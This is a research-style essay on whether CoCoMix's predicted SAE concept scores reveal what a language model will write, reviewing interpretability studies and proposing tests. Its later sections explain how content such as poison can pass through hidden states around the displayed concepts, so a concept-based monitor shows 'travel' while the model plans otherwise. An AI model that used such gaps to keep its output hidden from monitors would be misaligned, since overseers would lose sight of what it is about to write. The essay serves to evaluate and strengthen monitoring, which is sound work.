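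Omitting the poison concept from the training labels could even make the model harder to supervise. The concept's target probability would be zero at every position, so the concept loss would push its logit down even in text about poisons. The model would learn not to predict the concept, but its hidden states could still contain the information. A developer who wanted to detect or suppress text about poisons would do better to keep the label.

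A stronger version would use the SAE to find unsafe passages and leave them out of the next-token loss as well, or remove them from the training text. The model would then get little direct training in predicting the harmful details. But it would also lose harmless text that activates the same concept, such as safety advice and crime fiction, and would still learn from any unsafe passage the SAE missed.

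Training small models with and without the omitted labels would show how much the original suggestion achieves. The comparison should measure how well each model predicts held-out unsafe text, and how much further training the model without the labels needs to match the other. A low score for the poison concept wouldn't be enough evidence, because the concept loss would produce one even if the model had learned just as much about poisons.

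## Whether predicted concepts show what the model is about to say

A CoCoMix model scores 32,768 numbered concepts before it predicts each token. Tack and colleagues list interpretability as a core advantage of the method, because a person can look at these scores to see which concepts the model focuses on. But their published figures show only steered text, never the concepts that a model predicted while writing ordinary text. The claim therefore rests mostly on an argument, which needs five things to be true:

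1. A person can name what an SAE entry stands for.
2. The entry means the same in the trained model as in GPT-2.
3. The scores describe the coming text and don't just repeat the subject of the text so far.
4. The upper layers use the concept vectors instead of relying on the hidden states beside them.
5. The scores reach further ahead than the next word.

### Whether people can name SAE entries

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether an SAE from the OpenAI release that CoCoMix draws on separates two related facts about a city, its country and its continent. They gave GPT-2 a prompt about one city, such as Toronto, and set selected features to the values they take for another, such as Tokyo. If those features encode only the country, GPT-2 should place Toronto in Japan but still in North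 America.

A training procedure chose the features from each method that best show what the model is about to say. The table gives the results at layer 5, close to the layer that CoCoMix's SAE reads.

| Features changed | Country changes as intended | Continent stays the same | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single numbers in the hidden state | 97% | 49% | 73% |
| Entries of the OpenAI SAE | 88% | 53% | 70% |
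| Directions learned from labelled examples | 98% | 91% | 94% |

Changing nothing would score about 50% on average. The SAE did no better than the raw numbers, although the last row shows that GPT-2's hidden state does separate the two facts. The selection for "country" also included about 3% of the SAE's entries, which would be roughly 1,000 in an SAE of CoCoMix's size. Three other public SAEs for GPT-2 scored lower. The test covers only 40 cities and one pair of facts, so it is weak evidence about the other entries.

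Reading CoCoMix's scores requires single entries to be meaningful, and sparse probing tests this more directly. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used 113 yes-or-no tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues (2025). For each task, they searched a GPT-2 SAE for the entry that best separated the two kinds of text. The score is the chance that a random text with the property ranks above a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing. In a TopK SAE, the best entry scored 0.75 on average, which means it ranked one pair in four wrongly, and the best five together scored 0.80.

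Probing is also easier because it starts with a known property and uses labelled examples to find a matching entry. Someone interpreting a CoCoMix model starts with an entry, such as 15687, and has to work out its meaning, which may not be simple.

Explanations look much better under automated scoring, but a high score proves little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding some of the parts at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Explanations of the entries in these SAEs could still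 get high scores.

These results count against the idea that SAE entries are the model's own units of thought, but they count less against the weaker claim that people can name the entries. If a random direction has its highest values on texts about football, "football" is still a reasonable name for it, and a reader could use it.

Rare concepts are a bigger worry. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and checked which ones an SAE could recover. TopK, the type that CoCoMix uses, recovered 43% of the features, while three other designs recovered 7–9%. But all four found almost only the most frequent ones. An SAE is therefore most likely to miss the features that someone would look for when monitoring a model for unusual, dangerous subjects.

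### Whether another training run would find the same entries

Two SAEs that differ only in their random initialization can learn different entries. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. They counted an entry as reappearing if another SAE had one pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). With 32 active entries per token, as in CoCoMix's SAE, 62% of entries reappeared in nearly every run and 5% in almost none.

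CoCoMix's SAE has twice as many entries, and larger SAEs are less repeatable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that, for a different model, 91.8% of the entries in a 512-entry SAE had a match in a second run, compared with 54.5% in a 32,768-entry SAE. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for a 15-entry SAE and cites earlier work that found about 30% for large ones. The models and matching rules differ, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

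Differences between SAE training runs may matter less for CoCoMix because every CoCoMix model so far uses one fixed SAE. Entry 23843 is therefore the same entry in all of them. An entry can respond to the same texts every time even if no other SAE training run would find it.

The unstable entries also matter less to predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some of the stable entries from GPT-2's rebuilt hidden state raised next-token loss far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. CoCoMix chooses its labels by their estimated effect on the next token, so most of them probably come from the stable group.

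The stable entries are also easier to describe in terms of meaning. Automatic explanations of the unstable entries mention substrings 38.9% of the time, against 11.3% for the stable ones, whose explanations more often refer to phrases, grammatical roles and broader groups of meaning. Choi and colleagues show how to make SAEs even more repeatable by solving for the best active entries on each input instead of relying on a single encoder pass. Using their method in CoCoMix would require extra computation both to train the SAE and to label the pretraining text, because each token needs its own optimisation.

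### Whether an entry keeps its meaning in the new model

The name of an entry, such as "website address" for 23843, comes from GPT-2, but in the trained model the reader looks at the concept head's logit for 23843. The concept loss links the name to this logit by pushing the logit up wherever 23843 is a label.

However, a concept is labeled only where it seems to have helped GPT-2 predict the next token, not everywhere it is active. In the earlier ticket example, "ticketing" had the highest activation but was not a label, so the trained model would learn to give it a low score in a sentence about tickets. Reading the scores as a summary of the sentence would therefore be a mistake.

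An inactive entry with a negative value can also become a label, as "snow" did for the same sentence. If this happens often for some entry, its logit will rise in texts unrelated to its name. Counting how often each entry is a label while inactive would show which names are unreliable, and the count requires only GPT-2 and the SAE.

Tack and colleagues infer the shared meaning from their steering examples, because amplifying 23843 produced web addresses in both models.

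But steering tests how the upper layers respond to a large value for an entry, while reading the predicted concepts depends on when the concept head produces a large value. Suppose the head raised 23843 equally often before web addresses, phone numbers and street addresses, and the upper layers used the hidden state to tell them apart. Multiplying the logit by 10 might still produce a web address every time, but someone using the score to predict web addresses would be wrong two times out of three.

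A direct check would compare the concept head's highest-scoring concepts with GPT-2's labels on held-out text. A random choice of 32 concepts would include any given label once in 1,024 tries on average, which is too easy to beat, so the fair baseline is a fixed list of the 32 most common labels. Tack and colleagues report neither this check nor the value of the concept loss, so it is unclear how well even the largest model predicts GPT-2's concepts.

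Blind labelling would test whether the entries mean what their GPT-2 names say. For each of 100 random entries, someone would collect the passages on which the trained model's own logit for that entry is highest. People who had never seen GPT-2's names would describe what the passages share. Other people would try to match each description to the right GPT-2 name among several similar ones. Random selection is essential because hand-picked entries have already misled readers about how well SAE features steer models.

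### Coming text or current subject

The best reason to think the concept scores reflect what comes next is that the labels depend on the next token. If CoCoMix used the most active concepts as labels instead, the model could predict them well just by summarising the text so far.

Even so, the concept head has only the earlier text to work from, and the subject of a passage often helps to predict its next word. A high score for "prices" in a text about tickets might mean that a price is coming, or just that people who write about tickets often mention prices. The two can be separated with prompts in which the subject and the next word pull in different directions:

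| Prompt | Subject so far | Likely next word |
|---|---|---|
| "Our website is down, so please call the" | Websites | "office" |
| "The shop opens at nine. For prices, see our" | Shops | "website" |

If the score for website addresses is higher after the second prompt, the score reflects the upcoming text. A few hundred such pairs of prompts, covering many entries, would give a good estimate of how much the scores reflect upcoming text. Tack and colleagues compared activation labels with attribution labels only by perplexity, which doesn't measure this.

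Training also cannot make the concept scores show which of several possible words the model will pick, because the model computes the scores before it draws a word at random from its next-token probabilities. If "website" has a probability of 60% and "day" has 40%, the scores can reflect both options, but they are the same whichever word is drawn.

Any language model already assigns a probability to every possible next token, but concept scores might group those tokens usefully. A web address can begin in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability, and a single high score for "web address" would be much easier to notice than a long list of unlikely fragments. However, a list of tokens sorted into categories could offer something similar for an ordinary model.

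The display is also limited to GPT-2's concepts. A model eleven times its size will sometimes choose a word for reasons that GPT-2 doesn't represent, such as the next step of a calculation. In those cases the labels are still the four entries with the highest attribution scores, so the display always shows some concepts, and the reader can't tell whether a concept is helpful or only scored higher than other unhelpful ones.

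### The path around the concept vectors

The upper layers receive each token's hidden state as well as its concept vector, and the hidden state can contain information that the vector leaves out. A model can therefore plan a passage about poison, for example, even when none of the displayed concepts relate to poison.

A small example shows how. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, u and v, and the concept head computes three scores:

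travel = u

sport = −u

poison = 0.1 × v

TopK keeps only the highest score. The table compares two hidden states that differ only in v.

| Hidden state | Travel | Sport | Poison | Concept kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3 | −3 | 0.2 | Travel, at 3 |
| (3, −2) | 3 | −3 | −0.2 | Travel, at 3 |

The concept vectors are identical, so a reader sees "travel" both times. But the upper layers also receive v, and the model could write about poison when v is positive and about hotels when v is negative.

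Nothing in training discourages this. The next-token loss rewards the right word, whichever route the information takes. The concept loss rewards correct labels, so if "poison" was rarely a label, that loss did little to increase the weight the head puts on v. The hidden state can also carry more information. In the largest model it has 2,048 numbers, while the concept vector carries at most 32 concepts and their values. Content therefore goes through the hidden state by default, even when the model isn't concealing anything.

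A monitoring program could read all 32,768 scores instead of the top 32. In the example, it could then work out v from whether the poison score is 0.2 or −0.2. Because there are so many more concepts than numbers in the hidden state, the full list of scores probably preserves nearly everything in the hidden state. But a linear classifier trained on the full list can find only what the same kind of classifier could find in the hidden state itself. Researchers have long been able to train such classifiers on the hidden states of ordinary models, and this approach doesn't use the concepts' names.

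The upper layers provide a second way for the output to bypass the predicted concepts. In the two larger models, 18 layers of computation follow the concept head. The output may be determined only in those layers, after the displayed concept scores are fixed.

Some designs leave no path around the concepts. *Concept frustration* (2026) describes a concept bottleneck model as one that first estimates a list of known concepts, then predicts the outcome from those estimates alone. According to the same paper, accuracy may suffer when the outcome depends on concepts missing from the list. In text, almost every word depends on something missing from any list, so closing the path around the concepts in CoCoMix would probably raise perplexity, and lower perplexity is the main reason to use the method. Guide Labs accepted a partial bottleneck in Steerling-8B, where unnamed concepts and a remainder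 carry what the named concepts miss.

### Whether the upper layers use the concept vectors at all

The upper layers use the predicted concept vectors to some extent. In the tests on 69-million-parameter models, the full method reached a lower perplexity than either the concept loss alone or pause tokens. Steering also changed the text, which it couldn't do if the upper layers ignored the vectors.

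Neither result measures how much a finished model depends on the vectors. Steering with a multiplier of 10 produces vectors unlike any the upper layers received in training, so those layers could respond strongly to them and still barely respond to ordinary ones.

The perplexity results compare separate models trained with or without a given part, so they measure how much it helps to have that part during training. A finished model may depend on the part far more or far less than this suggests. At 69 million parameters, after 20 billion tokens, CoCoMix's next-token loss is 0.024 lower than the ordinary model's, out of about 3.2. Removing the concept vectors from the finished CoCoMix model might raise its loss by 0.001 or by 1, and the published results are consistent with either.

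The test is to replace every concept vector in a trained model with the average one and measure the loss on held-out text. This keeps the extra position and its typical content but removes anything specific to the passage. A second version replaces each vector with one from a different passage, which supplies specific but wrong content. Removing the vectors entirely is less informative, because the upper layers have never processed a sequence without them and the loss might rise for that reason alone.

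If the loss hardly moved in either case, the upper layers would be getting their information from the hidden states. If it rose sharply, the vectors would matter, but perhaps not because of the named concepts. At least 28 of the 32 concepts that TopK keeps aren't labels, and the model can use them for anything. Repeating the test while keeping only the four highest concepts would show how much of the effect comes from the part a person would read.

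Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2, in which they removed SAE entries and measured the loss. Tack and colleagues report no such test on a trained CoCoMix model.

### Two models that write the same text

Two models, A and B, could have the same lower layers and concept head but different upper layers. A's upper layers use the inserted concept vectors, while B's don't use them and instead compute the same information from the hidden states. This is possible in principle because the concept vector is a fixed function of the hidden state. For every prompt, A and B would show the same concept scores and give the same probability to every next word.

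If A's scores are a good forecast of its text, B's are exactly as good. So someone who only wants a warning of what the model is about to say needs evidence that the forecast is accurate. They don't need the fourth item in the list at the start, because the upper layers don't have to use the vectors for the forecast to be accurate.

Changing a concept score changes what A writes but has no effect on B, so explaining a sentence by pointing to a high score would be partly right for A and wrong for B. The two look the same until someone changes a vector, so no one could distinguish them by reading alone.

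The difference between A and B would also matter if a developer trained the models further without GPT-2's labels, for instance to follow instructions. B's scores could then stop matching its text without raising the next-token loss, since no later layer depends on them. In A, a change in the scores would change the concept vector, and training on the next-token loss would counteract the change if it made the text worse. This keeps the scores useful to A's upper layers, but over enough further training the score for "web address" could still come to mean something else. Anyone relying on the display would have to keep training with the concept loss, or repeat the checks against GPT-2 after every round of training.

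A real CoCoMix model presumably lies somewhere between A and B, and may lie in different places for different concepts.

### What happens before a function word

Suppose a model is writing "tickets are sold on the website". A person watching the concept scores hopes to learn that the model is about to mention a website.

At a position like "on", where the next token is "the", the labels are the concepts that most helped GPT-2 predict "the", perhaps one for prepositions and one for formal prose. The concept for web addresses may have no effect on the probability of "the", and then the concept loss does not push its score up. The predicted concepts relate to the next noun only from "the" onward, which gives the reader one word of notice.

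Tack and colleagues present concepts as a remedy for learning from superficial tokens such as "the". But wherever the next token in the training text is "the", the concept labels describe what makes "the" likely, so they are as superficial a target as the token itself.

A reader could pool the scores over a whole sentence, so that a few informative positions make up for many uninformative ones. This would help detect a subject that lasts, but anyone can see such a subject from the text already written.

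The better reply is that the concept vectors can affect predictions further ahead than the labels cover. The upper layers can read the vector at "on" when they predict every later word, so the losses at "website" and beyond also train it. If an early sign of the website would help predict later words, those losses would favor including it in the vector.

But those later losses don't give the entries names. Only the concept loss ties an entry to its meaning in GPT-2, and that loss covers only the next token. Any information about later text would have to go into whichever entries happened to be useful, which could be "snow" as easily as "web address". A person can therefore read what the channel predicts about the next token, but may be unable to read anything it carries about later text. Concepts that cover more text don't yet solve this problem. ConceptLM's span four tokens but have no names,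 while Steerling-8B's have names but describe whole chunks of text.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a design that targets longer stretches more directly. It reads the hidden states at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model, and compresses them into a few active concepts out of 32,768. A second network, which starts as a copy of the same model, must use these concepts to predict the text that follows, so training rewards only concepts that help with upcoming text. The design has the opposite weakness to CoCoMix's because the original model never uses the concepts. In this it resembles model B, though the weakness matters little to someone who only wants a forecast.

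### Testing the forecast itself

To test whether CoCoMix's concept scores contain information about more than the next word, one could train a classifier on the scores at the end of each sentence to predict something about the following sentence, such as whether it contains a price or a person's name. High accuracy alone would be weak evidence, because neighbouring sentences usually share a subject. The classifier should also do better than one that uses only the words so far and one that uses the next-token probabilities. Comparing it with a classifier trained on the whole hidden state would show how much information the top 32 concepts leave out.

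The most direct test is whether the scores help people recognize what the model wrote next. Readers would see the start of a passage written by a CoCoMix model and choose its real continuation from four options. Half the readers would also see the names of the highest-scoring concepts. The three wrong options would have to come from other passages on the same subject, because alternative continuations that the model wrote from the same point would all share the same scores.

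Guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the important comparison is between the two groups of readers. If readers with the text alone chose correctly 60% of the time, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 200 passages per group. Detecting a real gain of 5 points would take well over 1,000 passages per group, which is still a modest amount of work compared with training the model.

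Tack and colleagues report none of these tests. The table lists the closest experiments so far.

| Test | What it checks | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Replace or swap the concept vectors in a finished model | Whether the upper layers use them | Tack and colleagues trained separate models without the vectors; Gerasimov and colleagues removed entries from GPT-2 |
| Compare the scores with GPT-2's labels on new text | Whether the concept head follows GPT-2 | Training minimises this error, but the paper doesn't report it |
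| Describe random entries blind | Whether names carry over | Guide Labs had people rate names for Steerling-8B's concepts |
| Prompts whose subject and next word differ | Whether the scores look forward | Activation labels against attribution labels, judged by perplexity |
| Predict the next sentence from the scores | Whether they reach past one word | *Predictive Concept Decoders* trains concepts on upcoming text, for a different model |
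| Readers choose the continuation | Whether a person gains anything | None in either version's reported claims |

Replacing the vectors would be the easiest test to run first, because it needs no labels or human readers. The last test matters most for someone who wants to monitor a model. A CoCoMix model could pass or fail that test whether or not its upper layers used the concept vectors.
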